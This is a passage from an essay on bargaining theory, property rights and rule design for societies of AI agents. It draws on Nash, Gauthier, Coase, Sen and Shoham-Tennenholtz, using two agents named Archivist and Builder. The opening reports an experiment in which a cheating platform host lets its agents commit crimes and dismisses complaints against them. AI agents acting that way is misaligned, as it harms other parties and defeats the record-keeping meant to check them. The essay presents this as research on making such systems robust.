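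The final experiment concerned who runs the software. Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents among three organisations and let one of them, whose agents included Anchor, host the platform. There was no crime while the host was honest. When it cheated, it let its own agents commit 71 crimes, rejected all 42 complaints, and upheld all 55 of its own false accusations. Another version had no host, and an action took effect only if the other two organisations' computers accepted it. The same tricks then produced no crimes and no false convictions.

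The battery program should therefore not run only on Archivist's computer or only on Builder's. But requiring everyone's approval for an action also gives everyone a veto. In the experiment, the cheating organisation still approved the others' honest actions, so we can't tell from the result what happens when a party blocks such actions out of spite. Two of the researchers designed the record-keeping system and all three designed its rules. They registered their plans in advance and published every run, but they gave the agents no way to attack the system itself.

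### What a program cannot settle

A program can act only on what it controls, which in the brick contract is the battery and the locks. If Builder breaks through the wall and takes the bricks on day 12, the program can't put them back. A deposit of 25 hours, which Builder would lose by taking the bricks, wouldn't stop Builder if a customer offered it 60 hours for them right away.

The right size for a deposit depends on how much the agent posting it could gain by cheating. No amount of power would compensate Archivist for losing the scans of the lost record. But if Builder could gain at most 60 hours by destroying them, a 70-hour deposit would deter it, provided Archivist could prove what happened.

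A program also relies on outside facts. The scale in the loading bay measures only weight, so Archivist could fill the bay with worthless rubble and get its deposit back. Programmers call a source of such facts an oracle, and whoever controls the oracle controls the payment. Using several sensors reduces the effect of accidental errors. If three independent sensors are each wrong 5% of the time, a majority of them is wrong only about 0.7% of the time. But extra sensors don't help much against cheating if Archivist maintains all three.

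Some facts can't be verified by any sensor. Hyland-Wood and colleagues limited their rules to matters that a program can always decide, such as which tool an agent used and how often. They point out that such rules can't establish whether a permitted message is misleading. Nor can they establish whether Archivist scanned a wall with reasonable care.

Finally, a program also carries out any mistakes in a contract, which makes a bad agreement harder to escape. In one CT-Bench negotiation, GPT-4.1 offered its partner a red chip for a blue square. The partner noticed, but if it had agreed, the contract would have included a useless term and might have left the partner stranded. In ContractSim, about 15% of the agreements left at least one side no better off than with no deal, and models rarely included terms for unexpected events unless prompted.

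All contracts are incomplete, so better drafting can't remove the problem. If a storm closes the site on day 19, the program will still send Archivist's deposit to Builder the next day. The agents could agree that the program waits three days before any disputed payment so that a classifier can decide the dispute. This brings back a judge, which may be slow or biased, but the program can limit the damage by allowing the classifier to divide the 25 hours between Archivist and Builder in any proportion, but not to send them anywhere else.

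## Bargaining over the terms

A classifier with 25 hours of power to divide needs a principle for dividing it. Archivist and Builder have the same problem when they first choose a protocol, because many sets of rules would leave both better off than daily raiding, and they rank those sets differently. Social contract theory has this difficulty too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, Gerald Gaus argues that parties as varied as real people might agree that some contracts are better than none but disagree about which is best.

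### Nash's solution

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash described a bargain between two agents using a set of utility pairs and a disagreement point. The set contains every pair (u1, u2) that the agents could reach by agreement, including agreements to hold a lottery. The disagreement point (d1, d2) is the utility each agent gets if bargaining fails. Nash assumed that the agents are rational, bargain equally well, and know each other's preferences. He required any solution to meet four conditions.

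- Efficiency: no other available agreement is better for both agents.
- Symmetry: if the two agents' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Independence of scale: the result doesn't change if an agent's utilities are all multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing options that the agents would not have chosen doesn't change what they choose.

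Only one rule meets all four. It picks the agreement that maximises (u1 − d1)(u2 − d2), the product of the two gains.

Suppose a shared power plant would give Archivist and Builder 10 hours of power a day to divide, and each agent values every hour equally. Without an agreement, Archivist has 2 hours and Builder has 4 from their own generators, so an agreement adds 4 hours. The product of their gains is largest when each agent gains 2 hours, which gives a product of 4. Gains of 1 and 3 would give only 3. So Archivist gets 4 hours in total and Builder gets 6.

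The rule doesn't require comparing one agent's utility with the other's. Multiplying Archivist's points by 100 would make every product 100 times larger, so the same division would still have the largest product. The rule can therefore also be used for the swap of halls, where the agents' points have no common unit. Trading three shells for the two record halls gains Archivist 5 points and Builder 2, a product of 10. Trading two shells gains Archivist 6 and Builder nothing, a product of 0, so of these two swaps, the first is better under Nash's rule. If the points also reflect the agents' attitudes to risk, a lottery has a slightly larger product. With a one in eight chance that Builder hands over only one record hall for the three shells, the expected gains are 4.5 for Archivist and 2.25 for Builder, a product of 10.125.

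In his proof, Nash sets the scales so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the agreement with the largest product is (1, 1). No available pair can then add up to more than 2, because some lottery between that pair and (1, 1) would have a product larger than 1. All the available pairs therefore fit inside a larger, symmetric set in which no pair adds up to more than 2. Efficiency and symmetry require (1, 1) in that larger set. Removing the extra options does not change the choice, so (1, 1) is also the solution to the original problem.

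The result is not necessarily fair. The economist Ken Binmore, in *Social Contract II* (1988), argued that fairness requires comparing the agents' utilities, which Nash's conditions rule out. He treated the solution as a prediction of what self-interested agents would agree on under certain conditions. Builder gets 6 hours because it can manage better alone, whether or not it needs or deserves them more.

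### Patience and outside offers

The prediction is only useful if its conditions resemble a real negotiation. Binmore relied mainly on a model by Ariel Rubinstein in which two agents take turns making offers until one accepts. As the time between offers shrinks towards zero, the result approaches a weighted version of Nash's solution, in which the more patient agent has the greater weight. Archivist plans over centuries and Builder over building seasons, so Archivist has the advantage. If Builder discounts the future three times as fast as Archivist, Archivist gets 3 of the 4 extra hours, and each ends up with 5.

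The model also helps locate the disagreement point. Suppose Builder could move to another site and have 5 hours a day there, while Archivist would still have 2. Labour economists traditionally used such outside options as the disagreement point, which here would give Archivist 3.5 hours and Builder 6.5. Binmore argued that the disagreement point should usually be what the agents get while they are still negotiating. That is 2 hours for Archivist and 4 for Builder, which leads to a split of 4 and 6. Builder has no reason to leave for 5 hours when it can stay and get 6, so the outside offer changes nothing. If the other site offered 7 hours, Archivist would have to match it and keep 3.

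### What threats do to the result

In 1950 Nash also assumed that neither agent could affect the other without its consent. Suppose instead that Builder can threaten to wreck Archivist's generator, although doing so would reduce Builder's own power by 1 hour a day. The disagreement point moves from (2, 4) to (0, 3). An agreement now adds 7 hours, which the agents split equally, so Archivist gets 3.5 hours and Builder gets 6.5. The threat gains Builder half an hour a day even though it is never carried out. When the agents can divide the 10 hours freely, Archivist's share is (10 + d1 − d2)/2, so a threat raises the share of the agent making it if carrying it out would hurt the other agent more.

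In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his theory to such cases. In *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, Abreu and Pearce (2007) restate this extension as a two-stage game. Both agents first choose threats, which together determine the disagreement point, and then divide the gains by Nash's original rule. Suppose Archivist can reply by threatening to lock a gate on the way to Builder's generator. If Archivist locked it, Builder would lose 2 hours a day and Archivist would lose nothing. The table shows the final division, with Archivist's share first.

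| | Builder makes no threat | Builder threatens the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Archivist makes no threat | 4, 6 | 3.5, 6.5 |
| Archivist threatens to lock the gate | 5, 5 | 4.5, 5.5 |

Each agent does better by making its threat, whatever the other does, so both make threats and end up with 4.5 and 5.5 hours. Builder thought of making threats first, but is worse off than if neither agent could make them. The agents still share all 10 hours, because in theory they always agree and nobody carries out a threat. But each now has a reason to invest in ways to do damage. A machine that could do an extra hour of damage a day would bring its owner an extra half hour of power a day, even though it produces nothing.

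The theory requires agents to be bound to carry out their threats. Once Archivist has refused, Builder would only lose power by wrecking the generator, so Archivist may doubt that Builder would do it. Binmore objected to assuming that agents can commit themselves, because an agent can announce a commitment without being bound by it. Self-executing contracts weaken this objection. For example, Builder could give control of a wrecking machine to a program that starts it at noon unless Archivist signs. A protocol that provides self-executing contracts should not run this one.

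Reputation can have a similar effect. In Abreu and Pearce's model, two players affect each other while they bargain and can sign a binding contract at any time. Each player has a small chance of being a stubborn type, which follows a fixed strategy instead of looking for its best move. A rational player can get almost all of its share under Nash's theory of threats by imitating a stubborn type that demands exactly that share, accepts nothing less, and carries out the recommended threat while it waits. So Builder might actually damage the generator to look stubborn. With more than two parties, groups can also make threats, such as striking a deal without the others. Ray and Vohra (2024) analyse this case in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*.

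### Ignoring threats requires property rules

A protocol could require its members, or a classifier dividing a gain, to ignore the threat to the generator and use (2, 4). That rule would already assign property, though it appears only to govern conduct in bargaining.

Suppose Archivist's generator gets some of its fuel through a pipe that crosses one of Builder's halls. If Builder closed the pipe, Archivist would lose 1 hour a day and Builder would lose nothing. The disagreement point would be (1, 4) and the result would be 3.5 and 6.5, the same as with the threat to wreck the generator. The classifier therefore can't use the effect on the bargain to decide which threat to ignore. If it excludes the damage to the generator but allows Builder to close the pipe, it gives Archivist a claim to a working generator but not to the flow of fuel. If it excludes both, it gives Archivist a right of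 way through Builder's hall.

The protocol also can't avoid the question by banning every act that lowers another party's utility. Archivist loses points whenever Builder dismantles a hall, even one of Builder's own, so such a ban would give Archivist a veto over the whole site.

### Critch's boundaries

Critch, whose argument about stealing came up earlier, made a general version of this point in *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022). He uses "boundary" to mean something like a membrane that separates a living system from its surroundings, such as skin, a garden fence, a firewall or a national border. He thinks that economics and game theory lack this concept and that bargaining theory needs it. The post is the first in the *«Boundaries» Sequence*, which later applies the idea to AI alignment.

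His argument is roughly that a fixed "walk away price" makes sense only if there is somewhere safe to walk away to, and that boundaries provide that place. Utility functions have no natural zero, so bargaining theory measures gains from the disagreement point, which the best-known solutions treat as constant. In practice, what happens after talks fail often depends on what happened during them. For example, if someone makes an unacceptable threat in a business meeting, you may call the police instead of just going home.

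Critch would therefore look for the disagreement point in protections that exist before the talks begin. He first asks whether a physically strong boundary separates the agents. If not, he asks whether a convention protects a boundary between them. If there is no convention either, he asks whether the agents would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries before they knew which position they would occupy.

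One reader, Jan Kulveit, pointed out that research on living systems, including the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, had long recognised the importance of boundaries. Critch agreed, but replied that he had only claimed boundaries were missing from fields based on utility theory. Even for those fields, "missing" is a little strong. Nash's 1950 assumption that neither agent can affect the other without consent amounts to a perfect boundary, and Critch notes that Nash discussed the limits of a constant disagreement point in 1953. But neither of Nash's papers provides a way to decide where the boundary should be.

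Vladimir Nesov suggested that there may be a series of disagreement points. If a bargain fails, the agents may escalate the conflict and then bargain again within tighter, less comfortable limits. Archivist and Builder might fail to agree on power and start raiding, but still agree to spare the record halls. A protocol could set minimum rules that still apply when all other agreements have failed.

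The "coco" (cooperative-competitive) solution needs no constant disagreement point. In the example with two threats, it gives the same 4.5 and 5.5. Critch had written that it depends on transferable utility, which raises the difficulty of comparing utilities between agents. John Wentworth answered that it needs only money or something similar, with stakes small enough for each agent to value every unit about equally. Daniel Kokotajlo thought the stakes would be too large for that in the cases that matter most. Archivist already has this problem because no amount of power can replace the scans of the lost record.

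Another problem arises when agents care about what happens on the other side of the boundary. Suppose Builder has no use for the bricks in one of its own record halls, but threatens to demolish it anyway unless Archivist hands over some power. Archivist's fallback drops by 4 points, even though Builder never leaves its own property. Boundaries can therefore guarantee each agent's resources after talks fail, but not its utility. To stop such threats, the protocol has to limit owners' right to destroy what they own.

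### Gauthier's proviso

In *Morals by agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier proposed a moral test for the disagreement point. Under this test, nobody may enter the bargain better off by having made someone else worse off. He called it the proviso, after Locke's condition on taking land. It allows an agent to worsen another's position only when it must to avoid worsening its own.

Gauthier used the proviso to reject two other baselines. The economist James Buchanan started from what would happen without cooperation, including the results of theft and defence. John Harsanyi, another economist, followed Nash in starting from the threats. Suppose 1 of Builder's 4 hours comes from a solar panel it seized from Archivist last year. Dividing the gains equally then gives a different result from each of the three baselines.

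| Baseline | Disagreement point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Builder's threat to wreck the generator | 0, 3 | 3.5, 6.5 |
| What happens without cooperation | 2, 4 | 4, 6 |
| Gauthier's proviso | 3, 3 | 5, 5 |

Gauthier argued that without the proviso, cooperation tends to be unstable because it depends on things like ideology, historical accident or one side's better technology. If Builder got its share because it was strong enough to take the panel, Archivist has a reason to reopen the deal as soon as it becomes stronger than Builder.

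Binmore found Gauthier's arguments for this baseline ad hoc. He thought the parties' situation, not the theorist, should determine where bargaining starts. He also rejected Gauthier's claim that threats can be left out partly because rational agents would never carry them out. Threats can shape an agreement because the agents expect them to be carried out if there is no agreement. Gauthier's point holds for a threat that isn't credible, such as Builder's if nothing commits Builder to act, but not once a program or a reputation makes the threat believable.

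The proviso may also support weaker property rights than Gauthier wanted. *Liberties, Not Rights* argues that it implies extensive liberties to use physical things but relatively few rights against interference. Archivist and Builder would both have a liberty, in Hohfeld's sense, to dig the seam of clay. Gauthier accepted that someone who dumps waste in a river doesn't violate the proviso merely by killing fish downstream, since the polluter would be just as well off if nobody lived there. By the same reasoning, Builder could let its dust drift into a record hall without violating the proviso.

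This follows because Gauthier measured worsening by comparing an agent's situation with what it would have been in the other's absence, much like the no-interaction test for coercion. His test has the same trouble with the ten halls, since no agreement can give both agents what they would have had alone. The proviso works better for taking back a stolen panel than for deciding who should have had the halls in the first place.

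### Another way to divide the gains

Agents that accept the same disagreement point can still disagree about how to divide the gains above it. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed conditions and a solution that differ from Nash's. Each agent's best hope is the most it could get while the other gets no less than its disagreement payoff. Under their solution, both agents move the same fraction of the way from the disagreement point to their best hopes.

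With 10 hours to divide and a disagreement point of (2, 4), the best hopes are 6 for Archivist and 8 for Builder. Each agent goes half the way from its disagreement point to its best hope, so Archivist gets 4 hours and Builder gets 6, as in Nash's solution. If Builder's machines cannot use more than 6 hours a day, Nash's solution stays the same, because the limit removes only options that the agents would not have chosen. But Builder's best hope falls from 8 to 6. Each agent can now go two-thirds of the way, so Archivist gets about 4.67 hours and Builder about 5.33.

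Gauthier reached the same division for two agents by a different route. In his account, each agent first claims the most it could hope to get, then makes concessions. An agent's relative concession is (claim − result)/(claim − starting point), and Gauthier thought rational agents would minimize the larger of the two relative concessions. Here each agent's relative concession is a third. He reasoned that no agent can expect another to make a concession that it wouldn't make itself. Binmore replied that this argument uses "concession" in two senses, first for the formula and then for something an agent could reasonably be asked to give up. The argument also doesn't explain why the formula measures what a negotiator would care about.

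Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution can avoid a loss that Nash's solution imposes on one agent when a new option appears. Suppose two agents, Archivist and Builder, get 0 points each if they disagree. Either could have 10 with the other getting 0, or they could compromise at 7.5 each. Both solutions choose the compromise. Then a new machine makes it possible for Archivist to get 10 and Builder 7. Nash's solution picks this option because it raises the product of their points from 56.25 to 70. Builder loses half a point, even though the machine only added possibilities, and so would have a reason to hide or break it. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution instead uses a lottery that gives each agent about 7.7 on average, so both gain.

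Binmore didn't think this justified the solution, since in realistic models of bargaining an agent with better options doesn't always get a better deal. He knew of a negotiation procedure that leads to Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution, but it requires the agents to bid probabilities and a referee to run a lottery. He could not see why anyone would follow such rules. This objection is weaker for a protocol, since its designers can prescribe the procedure and appoint the referee.

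### Agents that follow different bargaining rules

The agents may fail to reach an agreement because they disagree about which solution to use. With the 6-hour limit in place, Builder might insist on Nash's solution and demand 6 hours, while Archivist insists on Kalai and Smorodinsky's and demands 4.67. Together, the demands exceed the 10 hours available by two-thirds of an hour. If neither agent gives way, they go back to 2 and 4 hours, and lose 4 hours a day between them.

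Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues studied this problem in learning agents in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021). In their simplest game, two agents get nothing unless they choose the same plan. One plan gives them 4 and 1, and the other gives them 2 and 2. An agent trained to maximise the total picks the first plan, while one trained to help whoever is worse off picks the second. Nash's rule, with the disagreement point at zero, recommends tossing a coin between the two plans. Each of these principles is respectable, but agents that follow different ones can end up with nothing.

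The researchers trained agents separately in four games and then paired them. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, like the prisoner's dilemma, the agents usually cooperated with partners they had never met. In games with several reasonable ways to cooperate, they did slightly worse even with partners trained on the same principle, and much worse with partners trained on a different one. In one of these games, two agents collected coins on a grid, and full cooperation benefited one more than the other. An agent concerned with equality would sometimes let the worse-off player take an extra coin. The other type of agent treated some of these moves as cheating and punished them.

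More flexible agents did better. Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a set of acceptable principles and a way to check whether its partner was cheating or following a different principle. If the partner was following a different principle, the agent chose again from its own set. These agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no principle in common.

But a stubborn agent can exploit a flexible one. If Archivist accepts either principle and Builder accepts only the one that favours Builder, they will use Builder's. Each owner therefore has a reason to make its agent stubborn, and two stubborn agents may never agree. The experiments also relied on each agent knowing the other's rewards and on a list of principles that the researchers wrote by hand.

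A later paper, *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024), studies a fallback that even stubborn agents would accept. The agents submit programs that can read each other's code and renegotiate if they would otherwise fail to agree. Under fairly mild assumptions about the agents' beliefs, each agent prefers to allow renegotiation at least up to its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. In the game with two plans, this would guarantee the agents payoffs of at least 2 and 1 instead of nothing, though they could still disagree about anything above that.

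A protocol could go further and name one bargaining rule as the default. Archivist and Builder would find it easiest to agree on the rule before they know which disputes will arise, because neither would yet know which rule will favour it.

### What trade can repair

The first assignment of rights matters less if the parties can trade afterwards. The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if bargaining costs nothing and the law defines rights clearly, people will trade until each right belongs to whoever values it most. One of his examples is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's crops. If the rancher is liable, he will build a fence when it costs less than paying for the damage. If he isn't liable, the farmer will pay for the same fence. Similarly, Builder sprayed water to control the demolition dust under all four rules.

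A protocol's designers can't know in advance which agent will make the best use of each machine, but if they give a crane to the wrong agent, a sale can correct the mistake. Coase stressed, though, that bargaining is costly in practice, so the agent that first receives a machine often keeps it. Even costless trade would not equalise holdings. Whoever is given the crane is richer for it, which is why the parties fight over the first assignment.

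Even with free bargaining, the initial assignment sometimes decides the final use as well. The server with the only scans of the lost record is worth 60 hours of power to Builder. If Archivist owns it, no payment would persuade Archivist to sell. If Builder owns it and Archivist has only 30 hours, Archivist would offer all 30, but Builder would refuse. The designers can't rely on trade to move irreplaceable things to the right owner, so they have to take more care over who receives them at the start.

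### What private information prevents

Nash and Coase described agents that know enough about each other to find a deal. In practice, each agent knows its own limit and has a reason to misstate it. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, for example, Builder gains by hiding that its machines can use only 6 hours.

Suppose Archivist owns an ordinary server and would sell it for 40 hours or more, while Builder would give up to 60. Neither knows the other's limit, and each considers every value from 0 to 100 equally likely. Each submits a sealed offer, and if Builder's is at least as high as Archivist's, they trade at the midpoint.

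Archivist will ask for more than 40 hours, since a higher price brings it more whenever the sale still goes through. Builder will offer less than 60 for a similar reason. In the standard equilibrium of this game, a seller whose minimum is s asks for 25 + 2s/3, and a buyer whose maximum is b offers 8.3 + 2b/3. Archivist therefore asks for about 51.7 hours and Builder offers about 48.3, so the sale fails, though both would have gained from a price of 50. The agents trade only when Builder's maximum is at least 25 hours above Archivist's minimum, which happens in about 28% of cases, although a sale would benefit both in half of all cases.

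A better procedure can't fix this. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no procedure that meets the following conditions can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

- Each side knows only its own value, and the possible values overlap, so neither can be sure that a sale would benefit both.
- Each side reports its value in whatever way serves it best.
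- Neither side takes part if it expects to lose by doing so.
- Nobody outside the deal adds money.

Suppose Builder gives the minimum Archivist reports, and Archivist receives the maximum Builder reports. Each agent's report then affects only whether the sale happens, not its own price, so neither gains by lying. But if Archivist reports 40 hours and Builder reports 60, Builder gives 40, Archivist receives 60, and someone has to supply the other 20. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that every procedure that always finds the good deals needs such a subsidy on average. Without a subsidy, no procedure does better in this example than the sealed prices, which capture about 84% of the possible gains.

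Agents can sometimes avoid or reduce the loss the theorem describes. If both agents know that Builder values the server at more than 50 hours and Archivist values it at less, they can trade at 50. Competition among many buyers and sellers also reduces the loss, because each has less influence on the price. AI agents might someday prove their limits to each other, but an owner who can edit an agent before the sale could have it prove a false limit.

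How the protocol assigns property can also help. In 1987 Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer proved that partners with equal shares in something can always arrange for whichever of them values it most to buy out the others, without a subsidy. Their result assumes that each partner's value comes from the same range with the same probabilities. An agent that doesn't know whether it will end up buying or selling has less reason to overstate or understate its value. If Archivist and Builder build a new crane together and expect to have about the same use for it, they might do better to own it equally than to give it to one of them and rely on a later sale.

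## Individual rights, collective choice and changing the rules

If Archivist and Builder own a crane together, they have to decide together how to use it. A protocol that covers both private and shared property might use two simple rules: each party decides about what it alone owns, and if every party prefers one outcome to another, the protocol must not choose the other. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that no method of collective choice can always satisfy both rules.

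### One book and two readers

Sen's example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, Prude and Lewd. Prude would like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would get even more enjoyment from making Prude read it.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
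| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |

Suppose each has the right to choose between reading the book and leaving it unread.

1. Lewd prefers reading it to leaving it unread, so "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads".
2. Prude prefers leaving it unread to reading it, so "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads".
3. Both prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so "Prude reads" ranks above "Lewd reads".

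The ranking is circular. Every outcome either violates someone's right or leaves both people worse off than they could have been.

The theorem shows that no method of collective choice can meet three weak conditions: accept any set of preferences, follow unanimous ones, and give at least two people the final say over one pair of outcomes each. In the book example the two pairs share an outcome, but they don't have to. Suppose one person decides between w and x, and another between y and z. If the first ranks the outcomes z, w, x, y and the second ranks them x, y, z, w, then w beats x by the first person's right and y beats z by the second's. But both prefer x to y and z to w, so every outcome is beaten by another.

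The hall trade has the same structure. Archivist and Builder each control two record halls and three shells. Archivist decides whether to keep its shells or let Builder dismantle them. Builder dismantles its own shells either way and decides whether to spare its record halls. The table shows their scores, with Archivist's first.

| | Builder dismantles its record halls | Builder spares them |
|---|---|---|
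| Archivist keeps its shells | 11, 10 | 19, 6 |
| Archivist gives up its shells | 8, 16 | 16, 12 |

Archivist gains 3 points by keeping its shells and Builder gains 4 by dismantling its record halls, whatever the other does. If both use their rights this way, they score 11 and 10, though both would prefer the 16 and 12 they would score if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the economist Ben Fine pointed out in 1975 that Sen's example can be read as one too.

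The conflict arises because Archivist cares what Builder does with Builder's own halls. If Archivist cared only about its own halls, it would lose 3 points and gain nothing by giving up the shells, so there would be no unanimous preference to conflict with the agents' rights. The economist Julian Blau proved that Sen's paradox always requires such "nosy" preferences. Sen suggested that people might learn to respect each other's personal choices, but Archivist and Builder won't change their utility functions. Letting each agent describe the site in its own terms wouldn't help either, because the philosopher Hun Chung has extended the theorem to people who conceptualise the same events differently, according to the science site Mapping Ignorance.

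### Giving up a right

In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed that a right should lapse when using it would leave its holder worse off. If Prude used the right to leave the book unread, Lewd would then use the right to read it. Prude would rather read the book than have Lewd read it, so Prude's right lapses. Lewd's right survives because "Prude reads" would displace "Lewd reads", and Lewd likes that outcome even better. Without Prude's claim there is no circle, and Prude reads the book.

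This removes the contradiction, but it takes away Prude's right by calculation, without asking Prude. It also rewards bluffing. Suppose Lewd really ranks "Prude reads" first, "nobody reads" second and "Lewd reads" last. If Lewd admits this, nobody reads the book, but if Lewd pretends to want it, Prude's right lapses and Prude reads it, which is Lewd's best outcome. A register that applied Gibbard's rule would need every party's full ranking and would have no good way to check it.

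A contract would at least require Prude's consent. Prude could agree to read the book if Lewd agreed not to, and both would sign, since both prefer that to "Lewd reads". But once Lewd has handed over the book, Prude would rather leave it unread. The contract therefore solves the problem only if someone can enforce it by checking that Prude is really reading, and Sen objected that such supervision would itself threaten liberty.

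The trade in halls needs less supervision, because the agents can exchange the halls themselves instead of promising how to use them. If Builder only promised to spare its record halls, it could take Archivist's shells and then gain 4 points by breaking the promise. If Archivist owns the record halls, it will want to keep them standing. The register can record both transfers at the same moment, and after that the halls need only ordinary property protection. Prude would still need supervision after receiving the book, because Prude doesn't want to do what the contract requires. The agents may also fail to reach a contract if each hides how much it would accept.

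### Keeping rights off the agenda

Robert Nozick thought Sen had misunderstood what rights do. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that rights remove some options rather than rank outcomes, and that people then choose collectively among the options left. Prude declines to read the book, which removes "Prude reads". Lewd decides to read it, which removes "nobody reads". Only "Lewd reads" remains, so there is nothing to vote on and no circular ranking. Both would still prefer "Prude reads", but they can get it only through a contract.

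Under this approach, a protocol would list the matters that no vote can change. Majority voting is a further reason to list each party's holdings, because for every division, some majority would gain by changing it, so no holding would ever be safe. Suppose Surveyor has joined, and the three agents vote on how to divide 12 hours of power. Archivist and Builder vote for 6 each. Surveyor then offers Archivist 8 hours and keeps 4, and the two of them outvote Builder. Builder responds by proposing to Surveyor that they take 6 hours each, which leaves Archivist with none.

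The list of matters removed from collective choice is hard to write when a matter affects several parties. If Builder's dust drifts into Archivist's hall, the protocol must specify whether the dust falls under Builder's right to build or Archivist's right to a clean hall before it can remove the matter from collective choice.

### Rights as permitted moves

In *Individual Rights Revisited*, Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) argued that Sen's definition of a right often conflicts with the ordinary idea of one. In their best-known example, two people each own a white shirt and a blue shirt, and each may wear either. The first wants their shirts to match, and the second wants them to differ.

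| Rank | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both white | First white, second blue |
| 2 | Both blue | First blue, second white |
| 3 | First white, second blue | Both white |
| 4 | First blue, second white | Both blue |

Neither knows the other's tastes, so each picks the shirt whose worst possible outcome is less bad. For both, the worst outcome of wearing white ranks third and the worst outcome of wearing blue ranks fourth, so both wear white. The second person would have preferred to wear blue while the first wore white. That outcome differs from the actual one only in the second person's own shirt, so by Sen's definition the second person's right has been violated, even though nobody stopped either of them from wearing either color.

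Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, attribute the problem to Sen's condition applying to a pair of outcomes regardless of what else could happen. If the first person owned only a white shirt and the second knew it, the second would wear blue, and Sen's definition would give the right answer. They also point out that Prude and Lewd can't both choose freely when there is only one copy of the book, so a planner has to allocate it first.

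The alternative is to define a right by the moves a party may make and the moves others may not make against it, much like Hohfeld's liberties and claims. This suits a register, because permitted moves can be listed without knowing what anyone wants. But some rights depend on motives. In Pattanaik and Xu's example, an employer may dismiss a worker, but not because of the worker's religion. Similarly, Archivist may stop selling power to Surveyor, but if it does so because Surveyor voted against it, Surveyor's right to vote is worth little, and the register would show the same refusal whatever the motive.

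Sen's conflict also arises under the new definition. In the table of hall scores, both agents make only permitted moves and still end up with scores of 11 and 10. Deb, Pattanaik and Razzolini (1997), in *Game forms, rights, and the efficiency of social outcomes*, identified which properties of the permitted moves produce such conflicts.

Sen replied by asking how a society decides which moves to permit. Suzumura and Yoshihara (2006), in *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights*, illustrate the question with a smoker and a non-smoker in a train compartment. The non-smoker most wants to stay in clean air, but would rather leave than breathe smoke. If the railway company lets the smoker smoke freely, the smoker does so and the non-smoker leaves. If smoking requires the non-smoker's permission, the non-smoker refuses and both stay. Their preferences are the same in both cases, so the outcomes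 differ only because the company chose different rules.

Suzumura and Yoshihara therefore study a two-stage procedure in which people first choose the rules collectively, then use their rights under them. Under certain conditions, a democratic procedure can choose liberal rules that apply whatever people turn out to want. This is possible mainly because people in the model can value the rules themselves as well as their results. Archivist and Builder get no points for procedures, so Archivist would judge each set of rules by how many halls it left standing, and Builder by how many it could dismantle.

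### Social laws

The computer scientists Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz treat the choice of permitted moves as an engineering problem in *On Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1995). A designer starts with the states each agent can be in, the actions it can take, and the goals it may need to reach. A social law forbids certain actions in certain states. The law is useful if every agent can still get from any of its goals to any other by a legal plan that works whatever the other agents do within the law.

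For example, suppose two robots share a circular track of four squares, and only one robot fits on a square. At each step, a robot can move one square clockwise or anticlockwise, or stay put. Each robot must be able to visit every square.

| Law | Result |
|---|---|
| No law | Robots going in opposite directions block each other |
| Nobody may move | No collisions, but nobody gets anywhere |
| Nobody may move anticlockwise | A parked robot can still block the one behind it |
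| Everyone must move clockwise at every step | No collisions, and each robot reaches any square within three steps |

Only the last law is useful. The robots can follow it without communicating or knowing each other's destinations.

Finding such a law becomes difficult as the system grows. If a law depends only on which square a robot is on, it either allows or forbids each action on each square. With four squares and three actions, there are 12 such choices and therefore 2¹², or 4,096, possible laws. With 20 squares, there are 2⁶⁰, more than a billion billion. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that a computer can check a proposed law quickly, but no method finds a useful law quickly in every case unless every problem with quickly checkable answers is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists doubt that. Some restricted versions are easier.

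More computing power won't help when the agents' goals conflict. If Archivist's goal is to keep all ten halls and Builder's is to dismantle them, no law lets both succeed. The designer has to guarantee something narrower, such as access to the halls each agent owns, and so must settle ownership first. The method also assumes that the agents obey the law. It assumes too that the designer foresaw every state they could be in, so someone has to change the law when the site changes.

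### Appointing a judge and amending the rules

A protocol has to specify who appoints its classifier, the body that rules on breaches. If both agents must agree on the appointment, either can block it. In a dispute over bricks, Archivist would benefit from blocking it, because the bricks would stay where they were.

They could instead take turns striking names from a list of five. Suppose Archivist ranks the candidates from A (best) to E (worst) and Builder ranks them in reverse. Archivist strikes E, Builder strikes A, Archivist strikes D, and Builder strikes B. This leaves C, the middle choice for both. Someone still has to draw up the list, preferably before the first dispute.

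Amendments raise a similar problem. Suppose a new road would give nine of ten parties 2 more hours of power a day each and take 1 hour from the tenth. If amendments need everyone's consent, the tenth can demand up to 18 hours for its vote. If they need only a majority, the nine can build the road without the tenth's consent, but they could also do so if the tenth lost 30 hours, more than all the others gained. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described how requiring more votes makes it harder for others to impose decisions on a party, but also makes any decision harder to reach.

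Unanimity also favours whoever likes the existing rules. On a site with two parties, even majority rule requires both to agree, so Archivist could block any change that made demolition easier.

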